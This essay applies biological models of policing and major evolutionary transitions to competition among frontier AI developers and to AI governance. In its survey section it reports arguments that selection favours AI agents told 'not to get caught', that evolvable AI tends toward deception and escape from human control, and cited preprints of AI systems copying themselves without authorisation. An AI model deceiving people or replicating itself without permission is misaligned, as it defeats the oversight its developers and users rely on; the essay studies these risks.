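# How AI developers differ from cells, genes and colony members, and what that means for AI governance

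## What is the comparison between AI developers and cells, genes or colony members?

A major evolutionary transition is an event in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes came together in chromosomes, single cells in animals and plants, and solitary insects in colonies. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events under one name in a 1995 book. Natural selection ought to reward any part that gains at its neighbours' expense, yet bodies and colonies mostly hold together, largely because something suppresses competition among the parts.

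The biological comparison is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) developers are to a governed industry what cells are to a body, genes to a genome, or workers to a colony. A small number of companies, the frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Each can gain by moving faster than the others, even when the speed makes the technology more dangerous for everybody. Some writers on AI suggest that if bodies and colonies solved a similar problem, governments might borrow the solution.

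### Genes, cells and workers

Biologists call it cheating when a trait makes one part of a group more successful at the group's expense. The term doesn't imply intention, since genes, for example, have no intentions.

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts one copy into each, and normally either copy has an even chance. This is called fair meiosis. A gene that beat these odds would reach more offspring, and a few genes do. In house mice, a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype impairs the sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy can pass it to more than nine in ten of his offspring, while males with two copies are usually sterile. Such genes stay rare for two reasons. First, a gene that harms rival sperm needs a companion gene to protect the sperm that carry it, and chromosomes swap segments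 before they separate, which tends to split the pair. Second, genes on the other chromosomes get no benefit from the uneven odds, and sterile sons don't pass them on either, so a mutation elsewhere that restores the even odds tends to spread.

A cell in a body cheats by ignoring the signals to stop dividing. It leaves more descendants than its neighbours for a while, and the result is cancer. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) uses cancer as its example of selection still acting on cells inside an organism. Several things limit this cheating. A body's cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so they are nearly identical genetically. Cells with damaged DNA usually destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many that don't. A tumour also nearly always dies with its host, because only eggs and sperm reach the next generation. *Autogenic transitions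 in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine shellfish, where some cancer cells pass from animal to animal, can survive the death of their host, and have evolved as lineages of their own.

A honeybee colony has one queen and tens of thousands of female workers. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker who lays passes on her own genes while her sisters forage. Yet in a colony with a healthy queen, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, because other workers eat the eggs that workers lay. Biologists call this policing, meaning effort spent to stop members gaining in ways that harm the group. Eating the eggs also helps the egg-eaters pass on their own genes. The queen mates with a dozen or so males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker shares more genes with the queen's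 son (her brother) than with a half-sister's son.

In each case, the parts lose the ability to reproduce on their own. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* defines a transition by that loss. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* adds that selection then no longer acts on the parts individually, which seems too strong given cancer and the t haplotype. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines an individual as a stable whole of interdependent parts, acting towards common reproductive goals, in which conflict is "attenuated". This definition fits the cases better because attenuated conflict can still intensify.

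Biologists also separate fraternal transitions, which unite relatives, from egalitarian ones, which unite unrelated partners. Bodies and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions, while the cell with a nucleus arose through an egalitarian one, when one microbe engulfed another of a different kind. Rival AI developers are not kin in any relevant sense, so if they resemble any of these, they resemble the microbes that merged. That makes the comparison harder to use, because unrelated partners can't rely on shared genes to align their interests. Rainey's 2026 paper argues that an egalitarian transition needs the partners' reproductive interests to align and a joint heredity to emerge.

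### The correspondences

Setting the cases side by side shows how far the comparison reaches.

| | Genome | Body | Honeybee colony | AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Gene | Cell | Worker | Frontier developer |
| Group | All the genes of one organism | The body | The colony | **No clear entry.** One country's developers, all developers, or society at large |
| Cheating | Entering more than half of the eggs or sperm | Dividing without limit | Laying eggs of one's own | Skipping safety work, or breaking a shared limit, to get ahead |
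| Policing | Genes elsewhere that restore even odds | Self-destruction of damaged cells; immune attack | Workers eating other workers' eggs | **Unclear in part.** Regulators, courts and auditors, who mostly stand outside the group |
| Reproduction of the group | The organism has offspring | The body produces eggs or sperm | The colony splits, and a swarm founds a new one | **No clear entry** |

The gap in the "group" row matters because nobody can say what counts as cheating without knowing which group it harms. Suppose a developer cuts its safety testing short because its government wants to stay ahead of a rival state. It may be a loyal member of its country's industry but a cheat within the world's. Biologists rarely face this ambiguity, since the group is whatever leaves offspring. Rainey treats a colony as a unit because colonies differ from one another and leave daughter colonies that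 resemble them. An industry leaves no offspring to identify it as the group, so the blank entry in the last row causes the gap in the "group" row.

The comparison may not fit even whole human societies. Rainey wrote in a 2023 paper that it is challenging, though not impossible, to argue that humans are the product of a transition to a new kind of individual, and he thinks a future transition to something like a beehive is improbable. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal's theme issue on the subject, also treats a human transition as a hypothesis.

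Readers who accept the comparison anyway tend to draw three recommendations from it. Governments should limit competition among developers, so that developers gain less by cheating. Governments or the developers themselves should police the competition that remains. And somebody should control who may train or copy a powerful model, much as a body controls which cells divide. All three could be good policy for reasons unrelated to biology. The biology would add a reason to expect them to work, but that reason depends on the rows of the table that are hardest to fill.

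### Who reasons about AI in evolutionary terms, and about which units

Most of the published evolutionary argument about AI concerns AI systems, or people together with AI systems.

Much of the later debate responds to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that natural selection can occur outside biology wherever there is variation, some retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in success. He expects AI agents to meet all three conditions because companies will adapt agents to different uses, copy the designs that do well and drop the others. He then argues that the winners will tend to be selfish. For example, if one firm instructs its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will sometimes do better. Over many rounds of selection,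 the market fills with agents like it. These rounds could be short, because software can produce many generations in the time a human generation takes.

Hendrycks grants that selection sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that AI development isn't such a case, at least when AI agents are left to compete. He proposes better-designed objectives for AI systems, constraints on what they can do, and institutions, including regulation. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he writes, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. In his account, the AI agents spread or die out, and companies are the environment that selects among them.

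Szathmáry has since taken up the subject in *Evolvable AI* (2026), written with the virologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. Drawing on decades of experiments with evolving software, they argue that selfish copying in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception.

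*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, puts the first proposal more starkly, saying that human control of AI reproduction must be centralised, and "absolute and complete". Any control short of perfect favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Livestock breeding has made animals easier to control over thousands of years, but the authors argue that breeders selected for traits with no bearing on control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which also helps a system to deceive people. The "major transition" they fear is one in which evolvable AI replaces or dominates humans, not one in which companies join into a larger whole.

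The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that everything depends on who controls reproduction. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had argued earlier that selection becomes less Darwinian the more that foresighted people direct it. On this view, AI systems so far resemble domesticated animals, and developers can select for docility even in a ruthless market. Boudry accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger, and disputes only how near that is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to precaution and added that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare catastrophic failures even under full control. They also cited preprints in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but conceded that this is not yet a consequence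 of evolution, which leaves Boudry's description of the present largely intact. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, took neither side on timing and complained that regulators can't apply the breeder–ecosystem distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

Rainey has studied whether humans and AI could merge into one evolutionary individual, and his 2023 paper calls such a merger likely. Children inherit their parents' genes. If parents also copied the algorithms on their AI devices to their children's devices, human–AI pairs would vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, so selection could act on the pair. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) developed the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) reports their view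 that the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. Rainey's 2026 paper sets out three possibilities. AI systems might persist and influence human evolution without reproducing, which broadly describes today's language models; they might form their own lineages and enter partnerships with people; or people might pass them on as part of how children develop. Only the last two could produce a new individual.

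One experiment in the 2023 paper is more relevant to developers than the merger thesis is. Rainey's group filled 60 small wells with an equal mix of two bacteria that differed only in the colour they glowed, red or green. Every 48 hours the researchers chose 30 of the 60 communities, used two samples of about a hundred cells from each to start 60 new wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, green had taken over after 35 rounds, because green cells grow slightly faster. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, the colour of an even mix, the mixture survived. Selection among groups had outweighed competition within them, without any policing by the cells themselves. But the researchers had 60 groups and could destroy half of them every two days, whereas no regulator has 60 AI industries to choose from.

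### The step from AI systems to companies

Of these authors, Michael Harré, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, comes nearest to treating companies as the parts. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) presents his own table of correspondences, which pairs "gene or single cell" with "person or firm", genetic inheritance with learning and social transmission, and gene regulation with rules, norms and laws. The table also includes an "evolutionary bottleneck", which is the point at which coordination becomes too complex to manage and is unrelated to the single cell from which a body grows. The firm is a part in the first row, but further down its success corresponds to the fitness of the whole organism.

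Harré's formal tool is the Price equation, which splits a change in some average trait into two sources. In words:

*average success × change in the average trait = (covariance of success and trait across groups) + (average covariance of success and trait inside groups)*

As an invented example, suppose there are two groups of four members, and each member either shows restraint or doesn't. The first group has three restrained members, who each leave 4 successors, and one unrestrained member, who leaves 5. The second has one restrained member, who leaves 1, and three unrestrained members, who leave 2 each. If successors copy their predecessors, the between-group term is +0.3125 and the within-group term is −0.1875. Their sum is 0.125, and dividing it by the average of 3 successors per member gives a rise of about 0.04. Restraint goes from half of all members to 54%, although restrained members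 leave fewer successors than unrestrained members of the same group.

Without the second group, the between-group term falls to zero, only competition inside the remaining group is left, and restraint declines. The experiment with the wells has the same limit, and it matters for AI because the candidates for "group" are a single world industry or a few national ones. As Harré's remarks on covariance make clear, the equation is only bookkeeping. It doesn't explain why the members of a group succeed or fail, or show whether a law could change that.

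Harré asks how a firm that deploys AI agents internally can keep those agents and its staff working towards the firm's objectives. He borrows his remedies from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources. He does not focus on frontier AI companies or the rivalry among them.

Extending the comparison to AI developers is therefore an inference. It combines the explanation of how bodies and colonies hold together with Hendrycks's picture of companies under competitive pressure, and treats the company like a cell. Some of the reasoning probably still applies, such as the warning about imperfect control. A rule that binds most developers may let the ones it misses dominate, whether or not companies evolve in any strict sense. Other parts of the reasoning rest on facts about cells, genes and workers that may not be true of companies, and five differences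 look most likely to matter.

AI developers do not reproduce together, so selection has no offspring industries to act on. A body grows from a single cell, which makes its cells near-copies of one another, but an industry has no such stage. Developers also do not share one fate, since one can prosper while another fails or while the public bears the harm. A developer can move its computing, staff or sales out of a government's reach, which a liver cell can't do. The people who run developers also choose their strategies, taking rivals and future rules into account.

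## What must hold for competition inside a group to be suppressed?

How much these differences matter depends on what the biological explanation requires. Kinship, which bodies and colonies have and rival companies lack, may not be one of the requirements. In a mathematical model of policing that the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank published in 1995, close relatives police each other less than strangers do, because they have less need to. *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank 1996) explains the model at greater length.

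### How the model works

Imagine a population made up of many groups. Each member has two inherited traits. Its competitiveness, z, is the effort it puts into taking resources from the rest of the group. Its policing, a, is the effort it puts into stopping everybody in the group, itself included, from doing that. The capitals Z and A stand for the group's averages, and c is the cost of policing. A member's fitness, roughly its expected number of successors, is

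*w = [A − c·a + (1 − A)·z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)·Z]*

The first bracket is the member's share of what the group produces. Policing protects a fraction A of the resources from competition, and members split it equally. They compete for the remaining 1 − A, where a member twice as competitive as the average gets twice the average share. The member's own policing reduces its share by c·a. The second bracket is the group's output, which falls as more competition escapes policing. In one of Frank's examples, overgrazing, a herder with too many animals gets more of the pasture than the others, but the pasture yields less for everyone.

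The model also uses relatedness, r, which here means how closely a member's group resembles that member, compared with the wider population. It runs from 0 to 1, and a group of clones has an r of 1. Even strangers have an r above 0, because each member makes up part of its own group's average. In a random group of N members, r is 1/N, so five strangers have an r of 0.2.

Without policing, a member's fitness is (z/Z)·(1 − Z), where z is its own competitiveness and Z is the group's average. If a member competes slightly harder, its share grows in proportion to (1 − r)/z, where r is relatedness within the group, while the group's output shrinks in proportion to r/(1 − z). Competitiveness settles where the two effects balance, at z = 1 − r. Output is then 1 − z, so every member's fitness equals r. Clones (r = 1) don't compete and lose no output, while five unrelated members lose four-fifths of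 their potential output, because each is related only to itself and r is therefore 1/5.

Now suppose a rare member puts a small effort a into policing. Its group resembles it to the degree r, so the group's average policing is r·a. The member gives up a fraction c·a of its share, and the group's output rises by a fraction (1 − r)·a. The member gains overall if r < 1 − c. Low relatedness favours policing because competition has destroyed more of the group's output, which leaves more to recover. In a group with an r of 0.9, competition has destroyed only a tenth of the output, so policing benefits the member only if c is below 0.1.

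Once policing is established, selection pushes it towards its maximum, a = 1. In the basic model, competitiveness rises as this happens, towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)], because members have to compete harder to gain anything from the shrinking part of life that policing doesn't reach. Members support fair rules but still strive for advantage within them. Frank compares this hidden competitiveness to the internal pressure of a deep-sea fish, which does no damage until the fish is brought to the surface. The effect depends on competing not directly reducing a member's own fitness. When Frank added such a reduction, competitiveness often rose at first and then declined once strong policing made most of the effort a waste.

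A company that lobbies for mandatory safety tests and then trains its next model as fast as the tests allow would fit this pattern. Its support for the rule could be sincere, but it would not show that the company had stopped racing.

### An example with five companies

Frank didn't apply the model to companies, and the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five companies have nothing in common except their market, so r = 1/5. Policing costs c = 0.2, competitiveness is 1 − r = 0.8, and a company's return stands in for fitness. With no policing, each company earns 0.200.

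One company now polices at a = 0.1, perhaps by paying for inspections of all five companies, so the average is 0.1/5 = 0.02. The bracketed term for that company is 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.98 = 0.98, and the industry's output is 1 − 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.216. The company therefore earns 0.98 × 0.216, or about 0.212, while the other four pay nothing and earn 0.216 each. The table gives the returns for this and other cases, all with competitiveness held at 0.8.

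| Who polices | Return to a company that polices | Return to a company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.200 |
| One company, at 0.1 | 0.212 | 0.216 |
| All five, at 0.1 | 0.274 | – |
| One company, at 1 | 0.288 | 0.360 |
| Four companies, at 1 | 0.672 | 0.840 |
| All five, at 1 | 0.800 | – |

The company that polices is better off than before but worse off than its rivals, and selection inside a group depends on how it compares with its rivals. If these five companies were the whole population, the share with the policing trait would fall from 20% to 19.7% in the next generation. If there were also a second group of five in which nobody polices, and all ten competed to fill the next generation, the share would rise from 10% to 10.2%, because the second group produces less. So policing spreads by selection only where groups compete with each other, which is a problem if there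 is only one AI industry. Companies could still choose to police for the higher return, though probably not if the reward goes to whoever is ahead.

The last two rows show a different problem. When the other four companies police fully, the fifth earns 0.840 if it leaves the policing to them and only 0.800 if it joins them. In the model, full policing persists despite this incentive only because of the double standard. At r = 0.2 and c = 0.2, competitiveness climbs towards 5, and at that level a single company that stopped policing would cut the industry's output, including its own return, to zero. If competitiveness stayed at 0.8, policing would not reach full strength.

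### Free riders, slow evolution and the price of policing

Economists and biologists call it second-order defection when a member behaves well but leaves punishing others to somebody else. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examined this in a model with two rounds. Members who cooperate in the first round can expel those who didn't, at a cost c to themselves, and their only reward is a better group in the second round. Policing starts to spread if c < K(d − r)/(1 − d), where d is the cost of cooperating and K is the weight of the second round relative to the first. With d = 0.5, r = 0.2 and K = 1, policing starts to spread if c is below 0.6. If the second round counts for only a quarter as much, the limit drops to 0.15, so members who expect the contest to end soon have little reason to police.

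Contributing to policing and obeying it are also separate traits. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* (Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues, 2013) models plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Plasmids make an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell, and a cell with too many plasmids grows slowly. A plasmid can cheat by making its share of the inhibitor but responding to it weakly. In the model, stable restraint therefore required plasmids to evolve both to make the inhibitor and to obey it, but selection inside the cell opposed obedience.

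In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) asked how quickly the two traits could evolve. They modelled each trait with one gene, in families of full siblings and half-siblings. Selection within families always worked against policing, because policing lowers an individual's fitness relative to its siblings, so only selection among families could favour it. For a given level of competition, selection among families was about twice as strong for full siblings as for half-siblings, so relatedness helps policing after all. Half-siblings end up with more policing only because they compete harder and have more competition to suppress. Policing can begin to spread if c is below 1/2 in families of full siblings and below 3/4 in families of half-siblings, the same thresholds as Frank's.

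Full policing was harder to reach, because many mixtures of police and free riders were stable until suitable mutations arrived in the right order. Brandvain and Wade estimated that this takes a number of generations on the order of one divided by the square of the mutation rate. If one copy in 100,000 mutates per generation, that is around ten billion generations, longer than any species lasts. Their objection doesn't weaken the comparison with companies, which can rewrite a rule without waiting for a mutation, but it does make Frank's end state a poor guide to what living groups look like.

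A more damaging objection is that the model takes the resources for policing out of a member's share of output, so a member of a ruined group gives up almost nothing to police. In the five-company example, the company that polices gives up 2% of 0.216, or about 0.004. *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (El Mouden, West and Gardner, 2010) drops the assumption that policing takes less from a member when selfishness dominates, and in its model selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

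A rough way to see why is to subtract the full cost c·a from fitness, however much the group produces. The company then earns 0.216 − 0.020 = 0.196, less than the 0.200 it earned before, so it has no reason to police. Policing now spreads only if c < r(1 − r), which is hard to meet when r is close to 0, because each member gains too little from policing, or close to 1, because there is too little competition to suppress.

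| Unrelated members | r | Highest cost at which policing spreads, in Frank's model | The same, if the cost doesn't shrink with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Inspecting a failing industry costs about as much as inspecting a healthy one, so the last column seems the better guide for companies. It reverses Frank's result for large groups. El Mouden and colleagues also found that selection works against policing in large groups, that full policing can evolve only if policing restores everything selfishness destroyed, and that groups keep policing more easily than they acquire it. The last finding suggests that companies might need an outside push only at the start, though nobody has tested this on them.

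### Who ends up doing the policing

Frank extended the model to let members have different amounts of resources and adjust their behaviour to match. All members turned out equally competitive, but those with more resources did more policing. A member whose resources exceed the average by α polices more than the average by α/c, where c is the resources used per unit of policing, so when c is small, a small advantage leads to a large difference in policing. With c = 0.1, half the group 7.5% above the average and the other half 7.5% below it, the richer half did twice the average amount of policing and the poorer half did none. All members ended up with equal fitness because the richer half used its whole advantage on policing.

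In 2003 Frank concluded that the well endowed members of a group "take over social control", and he gave three reasons to expect this generally. Strong members use up a smaller fraction of what they have when they suppress competition, they can control weak members more easily, and they gain more from order if most of the group's reproduction is theirs.

For AI, this would mean that the richest developers pay for the auditors, testing methods and standards bodies, while smaller ones benefit without paying. That may be better than no policing. But the model assumes that members split the protected resources equally, whoever pays for the protection. It doesn't cover the case where a large company writes the safety standard, and such a company may well write one that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

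Policing can also come from outside the membership. Frank treats domestication as a separate route, in which a powerful partner controls weaker ones, as an animal may control the microbes living inside it. If the host blocks behaviour that directly harms it, the host gains at once and its control can spread. If it only evens out the microbes' chances of reaching new hosts, the benefit comes many generations later, after the microbes have evolved to compete less. That kind of control spreads only if groups of hosts compete with each other. A government is more like the host than like a fellow microbe. By this reasoning, it has a direct motive to stop conduct that hurts its own citizens, but a much weaker one to restrain a race between AI developers if the dangers are distant or fall mostly abroad.

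### Evidence from bees and wasps

Egg-laying workers are the best example of what happens when relatives are free to cheat. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate the share of workers expected to lay eggs if nobody stopped them. A worker who lays eggs may have sons, but she stops foraging, so the colony raises fewer young. In a large colony, the expected share is (1 − R)/(1 + R), where R is the relatedness between two workers. (Unlike r in Frank's model, R doesn't count the worker herself.) If the queen mates once, R is 0.75 and the expected share is 14%. A honeybee queen mates with many males, which lowers R to about 0.3 and raises the expected share to 54%.

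When honeybee colonies lose their queen, they stop policing, and about 40% of their workers then lay eggs. In colonies with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% do. Workers are equally related in both, so kinship can't explain the difference. Policing is a better explanation, though losing the queen also changes what the colony has left to work for.

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared ten species, nine wasps and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed those eggs more reliably. In colonies without a queen, workers laid less in species where they were more closely related, as one would expect if relatives restrain themselves, but in colonies with a queen they laid more in those species. Ten species is a small sample, but it would be hard to explain both patterns by kinship alone.

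Any female honeybee larva could become a queen, and by the same kind of reasoning about half would be expected to try. Only about one in 10,000 becomes one, because adult workers decide which larvae get enough food. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't ration the food. Up to 20% of the females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus.

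All this is good evidence that enforcement can produce restraint that kinship doesn't. It is weaker evidence for the rule r < 1 − c, because worker policing needn't make a colony more productive. Frank models policing separately, as a shift in reproduction from the workers to the queen. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2n) to other workers' sons, where n is the effective number of males the queen mated with. The second value is 0.75 with one mate and 0.30 with ten. It falls below 1/2 once n exceeds 2, which is when policing should appear.

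Ratnieks and Wenseleers report an analysis of more than 100 species in which workers policed more often where they were more closely related to the queen's sons. They concede that much remains to be explained, since hornets, for example, police even though their queens mate only once. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* says biologists had neglected the other possible motive for policing, that egg-laying workers reduce the colony's labour. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary published with that study, concludes that workers police to make the colony more efficient, and not purely because of relatedness. That explanation is closer to Frank's 1995 model.

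Neither relatedness nor efficiency fully explains policing. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes a species whose workers ignore worker-laid eggs while the colony is young and police them once it has grown large. Relatedness stays constant, so it can't account for the change. The lack of policing in young colonies also seems to conflict with the efficiency explanation, since worker reproduction would harm them the most, but workers in young colonies don't seem to reproduce anyway.

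### Evidence from Swiss cantons

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, looked for the same relationships in Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police but apply one federal criminal code. He measured cheating by recorded crimes per resident and policing effort by police spending per resident. He used an index of similarity for relatedness, based on population size and the proportion of foreigners. Small cantons with few foreigners scored highest.

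Cantons with more similar residents had less crime once Kümmerli had controlled for police spending, with correlations of −0.56 in 2005, −0.71 in 2007 and −0.81 in 2009. They also spent less on police (−0.59, −0.53 and −0.54). Both results agree with the theory. But cantons that spent more on police had more crime, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.77, the opposite of what policing is meant to achieve. Kümmerli's explanation, which economists had reached before him, is that more crime leads cantons to spend more on police. He therefore compared changes over time. Between 2005 and 2007, crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that raised police spending and rose in the 6 that cut it. The correlation between changes in spending and changes in crime was −0.44.

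He counts this as full support for the theory, while cautioning that correlations can't establish causes. The caution deserves more weight than the claim of support, because the test over time compares only two years and barely reaches statistical significance. A bigger problem is that the similarity index largely separates cities from countryside. Basel-Stadt, a city canton, recorded about 109 crimes per 1,000 residents in 2009, and rural Appenzell Innerrhoden about 27. Commuters, nightlife and shops could produce that difference without anyone responding to how similar their neighbours are.

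Kümmerli took for granted that Swiss residents don't decide individually how much to contribute to policing, because their canton taxes them for it. This may be the more useful fact for AI governance. Compulsory payment prevents second-order free riding, in which people benefit from policing without contributing to it, and no member of Frank's groups can prevent that.

### The assumptions

Apart from the way it charges for policing, the model rests on four conditions that biologists can often take for granted.

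- Members share the group's output. The second bracket applies to all of them equally, so a member who damages the group damages itself. Without that bracket, the company that polices at 0.1 would get 0.98 and the others 1, which is what everyone had before, and it would have paid for nothing. AI developers meet this condition only so far as the harm from a dangerous model falls on developers and not on everybody else.
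- Many groups compete. In the plasmid case, Kentzoglanakis and colleagues say that the host cells must outnumber the plasmids in each cell. Five companies would then need more than five industries.
- Members can't leave. The plasmid case also requires that few plasmids move between cells. Even honeybees find ways out: workers of two Asian species, Ratnieks and Wenseleers report, lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing.
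- Members don't look ahead. Policing and competitiveness are inherited traits, and they change only because some members leave more successors than others. A company can read the table of returns and act on it. It might start policing at once, since even a lone company gains by it, or it might wait for somebody else to go first, since the others gain more.

Kinship isn't one of these conditions. Relatives need less policing because they restrain themselves, but strangers can police each other, and in Frank's version they have the most to gain by it. If the cost of policing doesn't fall when output falls, strangers will accept a higher cost when there are few of them. Five companies with nothing in common would accept a cost of up to 0.16, and fifty would accept almost none. Having something in common would raise r and change the limit, but c < r(1 − r) never allows a cost above 0.25. A handful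 of frontier developers is therefore not badly placed in this respect. A substitute for shared genes, such as a common culture or overlapping investors, would do little to make up for a missing condition.

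## Do AI developers reproduce, and do they have anything like a single-cell bottleneck?

In Frank's model, selection spreads policing only where groups compete to contribute offspring to the next generation. Companies meet some of the conditions for that process, but industries meet almost none.

### Whether companies reproduce

In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat (2024) lists much the same conditions for natural selection as Hendrycks applied to AI agents: variation, differences in success, and inheritance. AI developers meet the first two. They differ in how long they test a model before release, whether they let anyone download it, and how much they spend on safety research, and some of these differences affect how well they do. Inheritance is harder to find, because a company has no obvious offspring.

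In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described how firms could evolve without having offspring. They treated routines, a firm's settled ways of making, pricing and developing things, as the equivalent of genes. Profitable firms expand, so their routines govern a growing part of the industry, while firms with poor profits shrink or search for better routines. A firm that opens a new plant and runs it like its existing ones has passed its routines on. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen defended the idea more precisely in *The firm as an interactor* (2004). In their account, people copy routines, and the firm is the cohesive unit whose success or failure affects how often they do so.

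By that standard, AI developers do evolve. If a company that runs long safety tests wins customers, more of the world's AI models go through long tests. But in a major evolutionary transition, the parts stop reproducing separately, and a company that never reproduced can't make that change. A regulator could limit the company's growth, but it would remain as separate from its rivals as before.

AI developers come closest to reproducing through spin-offs, when employees leave to start a new company. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Some of them had helped to build GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, and they brought their knowledge of how to train large models with them, so to that extent the new company resembled its parent. The economist Steven Klepper found a similar pattern in the early American car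 industry, where the more successful firms produced more spin-offs, and those spin-offs tended to do better than other new entrants.

Companies keep learning from one another, though, which weakens the resemblance to reproduction. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every frontier developer now uses some version of it. Anthropic published a policy tying its safety measures to its models' capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI published a comparable framework that December. OpenAI may have copied its offshoot, or both may have drawn on the same proposals from outside evaluators. Either way, the policy didn't pass from parent to offspring, as an inherited trait would. Companies also merge and absorb one another's staff. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023. In 2024 Microsoft hired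 most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that carried on without them. These changes make it hard to count a company's offspring.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has raised the same difficulty about human culture generally. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, he argues that people learn from many members of their community and rarely copy one person closely, so a cultural variant has no clear parent and no lineage along which selection could build it up. For AI, this means a careful company can't start a lineage of careful companies. Good practice spreads when rivals copy it or hire people who know it. This can be much faster than reproduction, but it needn't depend on whether the careful company prospered.

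Rainey observes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that businesses vary and compete but "do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense". He suggests that AI might change this. If a business encoded its routines, accumulated knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce an organisation much like the original. Market competition might then favour the businesses that left the most faithful descendants, and would tend to keep the employees who complied with the AI's routines. Rainey is speculating about businesses in general. If he is right, companies would become more like free-living cells, which reproduce independently, but not more like the cells of a body.

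### One industry, or very few

An industry resembles a body less than a company does. The cells of a body can pass on their genes only through its eggs or sperm, whereas developers have no shared route into the next generation, and one that gets ahead keeps its gains.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the two terms of the Price equation. Five of ten companies are restrained, and every company starts with a return of 1. Restraint lowers a company's own return by 0.1, but every company's return rises by 0.3 times the share of its industry that is restrained. A company's return determines how much of the world's AI development it does in the next round, so growth stands in for reproduction. The table compares the results when the ten companies form one industry and when they form two industries of five.

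| Restrained companies in each industry | Share of variation that lies between industries | Between-group term | Within-group term | Restrained share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One industry: 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.025 | 47.7% |
| Two industries: 3 and 2 | 0.04 | +0.002 | −0.024 | 48.0% |
| Two industries: 4 and 1 | 0.36 | +0.018 | −0.016 | 50.2% |
| Two industries: 5 and 0 | 1 | +0.050 | 0 | 54.5% |

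The change in the restrained share is the sum of the two terms divided by the average return of 1.1. The restrained share grows only if the share of variation that lies between industries is larger than the cost of restraint divided by its benefit, which is one third here. Researchers on cultural evolution measure this share of variation in the field and call it cultural FST. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework* calculates it for 44 practices among three regional groups of Californian wine growers, on the reasoning that without variation among the units "there is nothing to select".

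A single world industry scores zero, however valuable restraint is. If the benefit were 3 instead of 0.3, the restrained share would still fall, only more slowly. Counting national industries separately improves the score but has other problems.

- The gain doesn't last. In the third row, unrestrained companies still outgrow restrained ones inside each industry. If nothing else changes, the restrained share rises for five rounds, peaks just below 51%, and then declines towards zero.
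- Luck matters more when there are few groups. Suppose a well-governed industry has a 60% chance of outlasting a badly governed one. With a single pair, the badly governed industry wins four times in ten. With 25 separate pairs, the well-governed side would win most of the contests about 85% of the time.
- The benefit may cross borders. If restraint in one country makes AI safer everywhere, companies in both industries gain equally from it. Every row of the table then gives 47.7%, even the last one, in which the restrained companies have an industry to themselves.

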